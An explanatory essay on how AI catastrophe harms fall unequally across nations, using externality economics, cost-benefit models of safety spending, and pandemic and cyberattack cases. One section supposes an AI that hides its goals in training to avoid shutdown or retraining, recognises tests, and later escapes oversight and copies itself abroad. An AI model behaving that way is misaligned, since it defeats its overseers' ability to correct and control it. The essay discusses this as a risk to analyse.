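# AI catastrophe outcomes whose harms fall unequally across nations

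## What makes AI risk external to the nation that creates it

A few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. When companies in one of these developer nations train and release a powerful model, people in other countries live with some of the consequences, although they had no say in the decision. How much of the danger falls on them depends on what goes wrong. If AI systems killed everyone, the developer nation's people would die too, but they might notice no effects if a criminal group used one of the nation's models to shut down a power grid on another continent.

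### From polluting factories to nations

Economists call a cost an externality when one person's decision imposes it on somebody else and the price of the product leaves it out. The usual example is pollution. As Helbling explains in *What Are Externalities?* (2010), a factory owner weighs production costs against profit and ignores the neighbours' medical bills. The private cost is then lower than the social cost, which is the total cost to everybody, so the factory produces too much. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax polluters according to the harm they do to others. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the two sides could bargain instead, but this needs clear property rights, low negotiation costs and full information on both sides.

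*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI companies, which keep the gains from frontier development but leave the cost of a possible catastrophe out of their decisions about what to scale up and release. A national government can partly correct this by taxing or regulating the companies on behalf of its own citizens, who are among the potential victims. It has much less reason to protect potential victims abroad, and no higher authority can compel it to, because international law imposes obligations on a country only if that country consents. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the economist William Nordhaus calls this the "Westphalian dilemma", after the 1648 treaty that recognised sovereign states.

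In a simple climate economics model from *Which Social Cost of Carbon?* (Kotchen 2016), each country benefits from its own emissions and suffers damage that grows with the whole world's emissions. A government that cares only about its own people lets emissions rise until the benefit of one more ton equals the damage that ton does at home. For the world as a whole, emissions should stop rising when the benefit equals the damage summed over all countries. With a global damage of $40 per ton, the American share was about $4.24, so a purely self-interested American government would ignore almost nine tenths of the harm.

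The government in this model still restrains itself a little because its own people suffer some of the damage, so Kotchen describes emissions as a global externality for individuals but a "global public bad" for countries. AI catastrophes range from harms that everyone shares to harms that fall entirely on outsiders. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the race to build human-level AI, covers the first extreme, in which disaster strikes all competitors equally. Damage to the power grid on another continent is close to the second.

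Kotchen's sum over all countries is roughly what a global planner would use, meaning an imagined decision-maker who counts every person's gains and losses equally, wherever that person lives. However, Kotchen measures climate damage in money, which roughly tracks the size of economies, so the American share is more than 10%, even though only about 4% of the people a global planner would count are American.

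### Which outcomes count

Researchers disagree about how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. The highest severity level was for more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggests a threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a threshold of 100 million deaths or something comparably bad.

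A threshold of 100 million deaths includes extinction but excludes many disasters that a developer nation could escape, so the remaining risk looks more widely shared. The lower threshold is therefore better for studying who suffers.

Four outcomes need separate treatment because they harm different groups of people. In extinction or loss of control, AI systems kill everyone, or they act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. A regional catastrophe kills a great many people in one part of the world and spares the rest of the world. In misuse abroad, somebody uses the developer nation's AI against people in other countries. In subordination, other nations can no longer refuse or resist the decisions of a nation that controls far stronger AI.

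Better engineering does not remove all four. Aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its controllers intend, would prevent a loss of control, but the controllers may intend harm. According to *Against racing to AGI*, solving alignment by itself eliminates only one of the five catastrophic risks the paper lists, and the remaining risks include deliberate misuse of aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI).

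Existing research barely addresses how the harm would be divided between nations. Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and AI developers, governments and standards bodies most responsible. This mismatch between roles could exist within a single country. Chin sorts risks by whether the effects stay with the people directly involved or reach third parties, regardless of nationality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that risks may show up differently across countries because their infrastructure, institutions and levels of AI use differ.

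*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that countries that adopt AI built elsewhere often cannot audit or monitor it well, which leaves them more exposed than the countries that built it. Well-governed countries also remain exposed, through shared infrastructure and supply chains. Even an accident could therefore hurt other countries more than the one that developed the AI, though it would seldom spare the developer nation completely.

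### Two measures of external risk

The relative burden of an outcome, r, is the harm per person in the developer nation divided by the harm per person worldwide. It equals 1 for extinction. It equals 0 if all the harm falls abroad, and drops below 0 if the developer nation gains. Let p be the probability of an outcome, h its harm per person worldwide (the total harm divided by the world's population) and s the developer nation's share of world population. The sums run over all the outcomes:

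Foreign share = Σ p·h·(1 − r·s) / Σ p·h

Unshared portion = Σ p·h·(1 − r) / Σ p·h

The foreign share, 1 − r·s, is the fraction of all expected harm that people outside the developer nation suffer, where r·s is the developer nation's own fraction. The unshared portion is the amount by which the average person in the developer nation is safer than the average person in the world.

In a hypothetical world of 100 people, 4 of them in the developer nation, extinction would kill 96 foreigners, so the foreign share of deaths would be 96%. But everyone would face the same danger, so the unshared portion would be zero. If a disaster instead killed ten people, all of them abroad, both measures would be 100%. Combining the two outcomes requires probabilities, and the ones below are chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

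| Outcome | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Foreign share | Unshared portion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 100 | 1 | 96% | 0% |
| Disaster abroad | 10% | 10 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Both | | | 2 | 98% | 50% |

The average person in this world has a 2% chance of dying, 1% from extinction and 1% from the disaster. A citizen of the developer nation faces only the 1% from extinction, which is half the average and gives the 50%. The foreign share hardly changes between the rows because F = 1 − s·(1 − U), where F is the foreign share, s is the nation's share of the world's population, and U is the unshared portion. For a nation with 4% of the world's people, F stays between 96% and 100% as U goes from zero to one. A high foreign share therefore mostly reflects the size of the country and is little guide to the kind of catastrophe.

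Subordination can push both the foreign share and the unshared portion past 100%. Suppose each of the 96 people abroad loses one unit of wellbeing and each of the four people in the developer nation gains one. The world loses 92 units on net and people abroad lose 96, so the foreign share is 104%. The relative burden is about −1.09 and the unshared portion about 209%. The developer nation's government then has a reason to want the outcome, which is worse than having no reason to prevent it. The formulas stop being useful if the gains come close to the losses, because the denominator approaches zero.

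A harder problem is that h has to put deaths, lost income and lost self-government on one scale. Saeri and colleagues faced this problem when they rated authoritarian lock-in, a lasting loss of democracy, at the same level as 1 million deaths. They concede that it might belong nearer to 100 million, and a hundredfold change in the weight of one outcome can easily determine the total.

### Which decision each measure fits

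In the 100-person world, removing the 1% risk of extinction would save one expected life, but only 0.04 of an expected life among the four people in the developer nation. If those four had to pay for this alone and cared only about themselves, they would pay at most a twenty-fifth of what the global planner would. This shortfall of 96% equals the foreign share, so the foreign share is the right measure when the developer nation alone pays for safety.

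If everyone shares the cost of prevention equally, each person pays a hundredth of the cost and gets a hundredth of the benefit. The four then want what the global planner wants, so there is no conflict, and the unshared portion is correctly zero. The unshared portion is the right measure when the costs of caution, including any benefits of AI that people give up, are spread evenly across the world's people. Sharing the cost does not help with the disaster abroad, because the four gain nothing from preventing it and would refuse to pay even a proportional share.

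Most real decisions fall somewhere in between. Let C be the cost of a safety measure, B the expected harm it prevents worldwide, c the fraction of the cost that the developer nation pays, and R the average relative burden of the harms it prevents, weighted by their size. A government that counts only its own citizens accepts the measure when

c·C < s·R·B

The global planner accepts it whenever C < B. If c = 1, the developer nation bears all of C, and setting c = s gives the even split. Extra testing before a release is probably near the first case, since the company's staff and shareholders bear most of the cost. A delay in medicines that AI would have helped to discover is nearer the second, because patients everywhere wait for them. But the developer nation can also lose its lead over rivals because of a delay, and foreigners don't share that loss.

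The assumption that a government ignores all harm to foreigners is a simplification. Kotchen lists ten countries, including the United States in 2016, that counted worldwide climate damage when they evaluated their own regulations, and shows that doing so can serve a country's own interest if others respond by cutting their emissions too. The measures describe how strong the incentive to ignore harm abroad is, but don't predict that every government will act on it.

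### The developer nations' share of the world's people

The United States had 347 million people in 2025, or 4.2% of the world's 8,232 million, and China had 1,416 million, or 17.2%, according to the United Nations estimates in *Projections by countries*, a table from INED, France's national demographic institute. Newer national figures barely change these shares. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the American population at 342.6 million in July 2026 and the world's at 8.2 billion, and the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) reports 1,404.9 million people at the end of 2025.

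For extinction, the foreign share of the deaths is about 96% if the United States causes it and 83% if China does. If the two governments acted as one and counted both populations as their own, it would be 79%. The United Nations projects that China's share of the world's population will fall to 6% by 2100, which would raise the foreign share for China to 94%. In all these cases, the unshared portion is zero because extinction would also kill everyone in the country that caused it.

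### AI safety as a global public good

The benefits of preventing an AI catastrophe cross borders, as the harms do. Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others (it is non-rival) and nobody can shut others out of it (it is non-excludable). Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as global examples, and explain why AI safety seems to be another. If a laboratory in California prevents a loss of control over an AI system, it also protects people in Lagos, and it cannot charge them for the protection. Each company or country can wait for others to pay (free-riding), so the world spends too little on prevention.

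People on both sides of the main rivalry have accepted a version of this argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It describes research on managing AI's risks as often an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property, and calls for sharing information for the global public good.

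The label fits some kinds of safety better than others. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety techniques can also make AI more capable, which gives governments a motive to keep them secret. A technique that makes AI obey its controllers protects everyone from a loss of control, but it doesn't protect people whom the controllers intend to dominate. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, published an early version of this worry, that some part of humanity might capture the benefits of superintelligent AI if governments led its development.

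Free-riding also has a limit. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", a member or members with so much at stake that they gain by providing a public good even if nobody else contributes. A developer nation could be in this position on extinction risk. Americans would make up only four percent of the victims, but that is more than 340 million people, and preventing their deaths could justify very large spending even by a government that gave foreigners no weight.

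## Extinction and permanent loss of human control

Extinction is the clearest example of an outcome that all nations share, so even a government that cares about nobody abroad has a motive to prevent it. That motive can justify a good deal of spending on safety, but it is weaker than a global planner's whenever the developer nation bears more than its share of the burden of caution or receives more than its share of the gains from taking the risk.

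### How people could lose control of AI

Developers train an AI system by scoring its outputs with a rule, called a reward function, and adjusting the system so that it scores higher. Writing everything people want into such a rule is hard. Shulman and Thornley collect examples of what goes wrong in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. One system learned to pause Tetris forever so that it would never lose. Another learned to run to the right end of a video game level, where its trainers had put a coin, and kept running there after they moved the coin.

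These mistakes did little harm because people could switch the systems off or change their reward functions. A far more capable system might work out that a shutdown or retraining would stop it from reaching its goal. It would then have a reason to perform well in training and hide the goal until AI systems together were strong enough to defeat any human response.

Oversight of the strongest models is still unreliable at the end of 2026. Developers can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but newer models solve more hard problems without writing their reasoning down. They also often recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Developers would therefore have trouble ruling out a hidden plan to take control in a more capable model, though none of this shows that a current model has one.

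### What self-interest alone would pay for

Shulman and Thornley ask how much the United States should spend on preventing global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

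Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package of measures that includes vaccine prototypes, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

Shulman and Thornley compare lives with dollars using the value of a statistical life, which American agencies derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one expected life, which is the lowest figure the U.S. Department of Transportation uses. At that value, the 181,500 or so American lives the package would save in expectation are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might arrive only at the end of the decade, they discount it by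 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

| | Cautious inputs | Inputs they find more reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk over the decade | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit divided by cost | 1.6 | 20 |

This calculation excludes foreign lives, which Shulman and Thornley mention only as an additional reason to act. It also depends little on future generations, since about 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to people who are already alive. Counting only those people still gives a benefit of $517 billion, more than the package costs.

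### Does the national case hold at the margin?

A ratio of 1.6 for the whole package doesn't show that every measure in it is worth funding. If the benefits only just exceed the costs on average, some measures probably cost more than they are worth, and a government can drop those and fund the best ones. The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is also an educated guess, and officials tend to distrust large spending decisions that depend on a guess.

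With the cautious inputs, the package pays for itself if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points, or a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing one. The AI measures need to achieve much less because they cost at most $10 billion, while biological defences make up more than nine tenths of the itemised cost. Spending $10 billion on AI safety would be worth it for Americans alone if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The objection about margins is serious for the package as a whole, but weak against the AI measures at this level of spending.

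Shulman and Thornley can also answer that their cautious inputs are all pessimistic at once. The discount rate is the hardest of these to dismiss as excessive caution. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office, withdrew the 2023 rules for benefit-cost analysis of federal programs and restored those of 1992, whose standard rate is 7%. But if the other inputs take their more reasonable values, a 7% rate still gives a ratio of about 14.

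The case depends much more on a country's size and wealth. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and its officials value a life at about £2 million. On the cautious assumptions, the same package would be worth roughly £37 billion to Britain but cost around £300 billion. A middle power might therefore refuse to pay for protection that the United States would buy, even though its citizens would die in the same catastrophe. It could still gain by joining a group of countries that share the cost.

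In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) arrives at even larger sums for AI alone. He values an American life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per person. In his baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable portion. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

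These inputs are very uncertain, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs it was at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending did too little to reduce it.

Country size also affects how much is worth spending. In the baseline, the first dollar of spending brings benefits worth about three dollars. Jones notes that if spending were five times less effective, the best amount would be zero. If the baseline describes American spending, the best amount would also be zero for a country with the same income per head and a fifth of the people, because each dollar it spent would protect only a fifth as many of its own citizens.

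### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Spending money on safety is one decision, and whether to build the dangerous technology at all is another. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models the second. A society can leave AI alone and keep growing at 2% a year, or adopt it and grow at 10%, with a one-time probability δ that everyone dies. Let U₀ be the society's expected wellbeing without AI and U₁ its wellbeing with AI if it survives. Death counts as zero, so adoption is worthwhile when

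(1 − δ)·U₁ > U₀

and the highest acceptable risk is δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

The result depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a parameter γ. When γ = 2, doubling a person's consumption halves the benefit of the next doubling. Jones sets the value of a year of life in the United States at six times yearly consumption, about $250,000 against $40,000. If c is consumption and today's American level is 1, the wellbeing from one year of life is then

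u(c) = 7 − 1/c

An American today gets 6 units of well-being from each year of life, and someone with unlimited wealth would get 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore raise that American's well-being by only a sixth, while a person who dies loses all of it.

The future also counts for less the further away it is. In the model the discount is 2% a year, half of it from ordinary mortality and half from impatience adjusted for births. Adding up all future years gives

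U₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

U₁ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7

Adoption raises wellbeing by about 5%, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. The thresholds for other assumptions vary enormously.

| How quickly extra money loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
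| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives raise the extinction risk people would accept more than any amount of money does. If AI cut yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model would double to 200 years, and people would accept more than a one-in-four chance of extinction in exchange. Jones explains that deaths avoided and deaths risked are in the same units, so the diminishing value of extra money doesn't shrink the benefit.

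All this assumes a single choice between adopting AI and doing without it. Jones leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has lowered the risk. The journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), addresses the same question of when to continue and when to stop. An extension of the model for non-specialists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, calculated how long a pause should last, but its code contained an error. A correction in August 2025 showed that a pause is the best choice for some inputs after all. The error did not affect the thresholds in the table.

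### The same death, but unequal gains

Population size cancels out of Jones's simple model, because everyone gains the same amount from growth and everyone dies if AI goes wrong. A nation of 340 million therefore accepts the same risk as a world of 8 billion. If the model left out nothing important, a shared catastrophe would need no international correction, because a nation developing AI and considering only its own people would already choose the same risk as a planner for the whole world.

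But the gains from AI may differ between countries even when the deaths do not. Suppose people in a developer nation with 4% of the world's population would accept a 3% risk of extinction for the gains they expect, while the average foreigner, who expects much less, would accept 0.5%. If every death is an equal loss, the global planner's limit is the average over all people:

0.04 × 3% + 0.96 × 0.5% = 0.6%

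If the risk were between 0.6% and 3%, the developer nation would go ahead with the project and the planner would stop it. At a 2% risk, expected deaths would be about 165 million in a world of 8.2 billion, including some 7 million in the developer nation. Its citizens would face the same risk as everyone else and still approve, because they consider their own gains worth a risk of up to 3%.

The unshared portion is zero throughout this example because it measures only how the harm is divided. The conflict arises because the developer nation has 4% of the world's people but would receive 20% of the gains. Stopping the project would therefore deprive it of five times its proportional share, so its limit is 3%, five times the planner's 0.6%. If the same total gains were divided equally among everyone, people in the developer nation would also accept only 0.6%, and there would be no conflict.

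The gap in this example requires most of the extra growth from AI to stay in the developer nation, which is possible but far from certain. In the version of Jones's model with γ = 2, an average American accepts a 3% risk if AI raises growth from 2% to about 4.7% a year, while someone equally rich accepts a 0.5% risk if AI raises growth only to 2.3%.

If AI brought 10% growth to every country, or cures that halved mortality everywhere, the average foreigner might instead want to go faster than the developer nation does. Poorer people benefit more from an extra dollar, and Jones points out that they would be more willing to gamble for much higher living standards. A person with half the average American consumption would accept a 10% risk in exchange for 10% growth, twice the risk an average American would accept. The example therefore shows that nations may disagree even when the deaths would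 be shared, but it leaves open which side would be more cautious.

A second gap appears when the developer nation alone pays for safety, because it counts only its own citizens, about one twenty-fifth of the lives saved. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to the United States, and nearly $18 trillion if every life in the world is valued equally. If a measure that achieves this costs $100 billion, the benefit to the United States alone justifies it, so shared danger is enough for a government that calculates well to adopt it. At $1 trillion, the measure costs more than it is worth to the United States, though still far less than it is worth to the world. Shulman and Thornley use a $1 trillion measure as an example of what a coalition should fund together.

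The $18 trillion figure depends on valuing a life in a poor country at the American rate. Governments usually value lives by what their own citizens can afford to pay. That method would make the total much smaller, but the global planner would not use it.

### Would a government act on its own interest?

Carl Shulman has argued that rational regulators would refuse to risk society for small gains. A 1% chance of destroying it would be enough for them to commit immense resources and delay a dangerous technology until engineers had tested it properly. He has in mind the regulators of a single world state, so rivalry between nations would remain a problem even if every nation reasoned well. The argument still rules out many risks for a national government, such as letting a company endanger 340 million citizens to release a product a few months earlier.

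Governments have often neglected dangers to their own people, as Shulman concedes. American policy during the COVID-19 pandemic failed to serve American interests, or even the re-election hopes of the politicians in charge. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. On that estimate, it would be worth spending up to $32 billion a year to lower the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. The government spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and Shulman and Thornley find that funding for pandemic prevention has not risen much since.

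The shortfall looks larger for AI. They put spending on reducing the risk of a global AI catastrophe at less than $100 million a year. Their own proposal of up to $1 billion a year is at least ten times that, and 1% of American GDP is more than 3,000 times that. The $100 million may leave out helpful work that AI companies do to make their products reliable. Even so, a factor of 3,000 is far larger than the factor of 25 between the American and world populations. If Jones's figures are roughly right, most of the present underspending on extinction risk would still be a mistake if the United States counted only American lives.

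Shulman and Thornley explain the neglect partly by psychology, since people find it hard to imagine a catastrophe of this size, and partly by incentives. Citizens free-ride on one another, as economists describe countries doing, because a citizen who campaigns for safety bears a large part of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit. Politicians also gain few votes from preventing something most voters have never considered.

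The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit COVID-19, which killed about 0.3% of those it infected. Jones uses this comparison to make large spending on AI safety seem less strange. But COVID-19 was already killing people by the time people stayed at home. A government that waits for the same kind of evidence about a loss of control may get it too late to respond.

### Whether future generations count

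Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician Andrew Leigh, points out that these people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Moral philosophers disagree about whether their absence is a loss. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so a future without happy people is worse than one with them. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist are not harmed.

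A government that counts future people must decide how much to discount their lives. Leigh shows that the usual discount rates give odd results over long periods. At 5% a year, one life today outweighs more than 8 billion lives five centuries from now.

Jones finds that counting even one future generation as large as the present one nearly doubles optimal spending, from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable level of risk. In the case where AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. The 91% result is hard to take as advice, but Jones obtains a similar one in a simpler model, where someone who only adds up life-years would accept up to a 50% chance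 of extinction in exchange for doubling every lifespan.

Shulman and Thornley would leave future people out of the main calculation. They worry that a government that gave future people full weight would impose extreme burdens on living citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject this. Instead, they would count what citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If each American gave $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year for projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

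The same method could include what citizens would pay to protect foreigners. Unless people were very generous, including this would narrow the gap between the nation and the planner only a little, because $5 a year from every American is tiny next to the $17 trillion that the cautious calculation leaves out.

Counting future generations does little by itself to change the gap between national and global stakes. Extinction would prevent the descendants of Americans and of everyone else from being born, so counting them raises both stakes in roughly the same proportion. If a country developing AI cared about its own distant descendants, it would spend far more on safety, but it would still leave out the descendants of the other 96% of the world's population.

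### Could a loss of control fall unevenly?

Some people might survive a loss of control, so it need not harm everyone equally. Shulman and Thornley consider a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion of a projected 9 billion people, and they assume that everyone is equally likely to die. A rich country with large food stocks and working hospitals might have a below-average death rate. If Americans died at less than about 62% of the world's average rate, the cautious estimate of the benefit to the United States would fall below the $400 billion cost of their proposed prevention package.

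People might also permanently lose control of AI systems but survive. How the systems then treated different nations would depend on goals that their developers failed to understand or correct. Training might leave the systems with some preference for the developer nation, and its people would then suffer less. But if the systems' goals differed from what their developers intended in every other respect, they might well differ in this one too. Without evidence either way, it is reasonable to start by assuming that nations would suffer equally, though with much less confidence than in the case of extinction.

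Loss of control would harm nations most unequally if people stopped it early. An AI system might, for example, escape its developer's oversight, run copies of itself in several countries and disrupt power and banking for months before engineers shut it down. The developer nation could easily suffer most, since its economy may depend more on AI and the system would start inside its networks. But that nation would also have the engineers who know the system best and the authority to switch off the data centres. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* argued that countries that adopt AI from abroad often cannot monitor it well. These countries might also have to wait for help. The relative burden could therefore be above 1 or well below it.

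The importance of these partial cases depends on their size as well as their probability. Suppose there is a 1% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a loss of control that is stopped early but kills 1% of the world's people, all of them outside the developer nation. The smaller event is ten times as likely as extinction but causes only a tenth as many expected deaths, so the unshared portion of the expected deaths from both is 9%. That portion was 50% in the 100-person example because the disaster there killed ten times as large a share of the people.

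## Regional catastrophes that humanity survives

AI could also help cause a pandemic, a collapse of computer networks or a war that kills a great many people without threatening the survival of humanity. Past events suggest that distance would protect a developer nation from only some of these disasters. COVID-19 killed Americans at about one and a half times the world's average rate, and a 2017 cyberattack on Ukraine cost two American companies more than a billion dollars. But hunger caused by distant wars has mostly spared the United States.

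AI did not cause any of these events. They show how harm spreads after a disaster has begun and who suffers, but not how much AI adds to the danger. Estimating that requires separate evidence, and the best evidence concerns pandemics.

### How much AI adds to the risk of a pandemic

Someone who wants to start a pandemic has to obtain or build a pathogen, grow it, keep it infectious and release it. Many attempts would fail in the laboratory for reasons a beginner could not identify. An AI system that can explain these failures partly replaces the expert the attacker lacks.

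In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests with the nonprofit SecureBio showed that a model available in spring 2025 already had. The specialists also thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA and strengthening safeguards on AI models would together lower the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%.

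The fivefold increase is an opinion about events that have never happened, and answering written questions about a virus is easier than growing one. But the figure is a direct estimate of AI's contribution, and there is no equally clear one for infrastructure failure or war.

### Who dies in a pandemic

Passengers can carry a respiratory virus before they know they are ill, so it reaches countries with busy airports early. The first COVID-19 cases appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, but the highest death rates of 2020 were in Europe and the Americas. The World Health Organization's *World health statistics 2026* gives a toll of 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, meaning deaths above the number that earlier trends would predict. That is about three times the 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths that countries reported. The excess includes infected people who were never tested and people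 who died because hospitals were overwhelmed.

Dividing each income group's share of the deaths by its approximate share of the world's people gives a rough relative burden.

| Countries | Share of excess deaths, 2020–2023 | Approximate share of population | Relative burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 24% | 17% | 1.4 |
| Upper-middle-income | 35% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Lower-middle-income | 37% | 39% | 0.9 |
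| Low-income | 4% | 9% | 0.4 |

High-income countries had better hospitals and bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccine doses, yet they had a higher rate of excess deaths than the rest of the world. This was mainly because their populations are older, and 65% of the excess deaths were among people aged 65 or over. When WHO adjusted the rates for age, they fell in high-income countries and rose considerably in the two poorer income groups. WHO suggests that weaker health systems and later government action may explain the difference.

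The BMJ reports an earlier WHO estimate of 932,458 excess deaths in the United States in 2020 and 2021. The world total for those years was 14.9 million, according to the Pan American Health Organization release *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*. The United States had 6.3% of the deaths and 4.2% of the world's people, a relative burden of 1.5. The ratio is about the same for the Americas as a whole, which had about 20% of the deaths and 13% of the people in the newer figures.

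A relative burden of 1.5 makes the unshared portion −50%. If everyone in the world shared the cost of preventing such a pandemic equally, a purely self-interested American government would accept a price 1.5 times as high as the global planner would. If the United States had to pay alone, it would pay only up to about 6% of what prevention is worth to the world.

The figure for high-income countries as a group is less certain than the one for the United States. The earlier estimate attributed only 15% of the deaths to them, which would put their relative burden close to 1. The newer one covers two more years, uses different methods and follows the current World Bank income groups, in which Russia counts as high-income. Russia was one of the ten countries that together had 68% of the deaths in the earlier estimate, so reclassifying it noticeably changes the high-income share.

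Rich countries also keep much better records of deaths. More than 90% of high-income countries reported their total deaths throughout the pandemic, compared with fewer than half of lower-middle-income countries and no low-income countries. The 4% for low-income countries therefore comes from statistical modelling, and the true number could be quite different.

Government policy also affected death rates. Some countries in WHO's Western Pacific Region, which includes China, kept excess deaths low in 2020 and 2021 with strict controls. Their death rates rose in 2022, when they relaxed the controls and the Omicron variant spread. A country that can close itself off for two years gains time to vaccinate its people, but the controls are expensive.

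### Would an engineered pathogen spread the same way?

Another pathogen might kill different groups of people than COVID-19 did. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed many young adults, and India lost more people than any other country. If a disease were equally deadly at every age, rich countries would no longer be at a disadvantage because their populations are older. The age-adjusted rates would then be the better guide, and the relative burden of the United States might well fall below 1.

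How a disease spreads can matter even more. The Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 killed more than 11,000 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and two in the United States, where the relative burden was below 0.01. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with the body fluids of people who are already ill, so a well-equipped hospital can isolate its patients and stop an outbreak.

But a pathogen that stays in one region is unlikely to kill tens of millions of people. Someone engineering a pandemic would probably choose or build a pathogen that spreads easily, and borders do little to stop such pathogens. For pandemics as large as COVID-19, a U.S. relative burden of about 0.5 to 1.5 seems more plausible than one near zero.

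The harm to Americans alone can justify a good deal of prevention. If the safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey lowered the yearly risk from 1.5% to 0.4%, and the pandemic they prevented would have been as deadly as COVID-19, they would save about 243,000 lives a year in expectation. About 15,000 of those lives would be American if the American share of deaths stayed at 6.3%. At $7 million per life, the low value in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, saving them is worth about $107 billion a year to the United States. A typical pandemic above the survey's threshold might be much smaller than COVID-19. If it killed a tenth as many people, the benefit would still be about $11 billion a year.

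### When shared software fails

Malware can cross an ocean in minutes through computer networks. In June 2017, hackers hid a program now known as NotPetya in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military for the attack. NotPetya copied itself to other machines using stolen passwords and a flaw in Microsoft Windows, then made the data on each infected computer unreadable. It exploited the flaw with a US National Security Agency tool that had leaked a few months earlier.

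A Ukrainian minister estimated that the attack wiped a tenth of the country's computers. The malware then spread abroad through the internal networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to rebuild most of its computer systems, and the malware even reached Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. Two American companies, the drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx, together lost about $1.3 billion.

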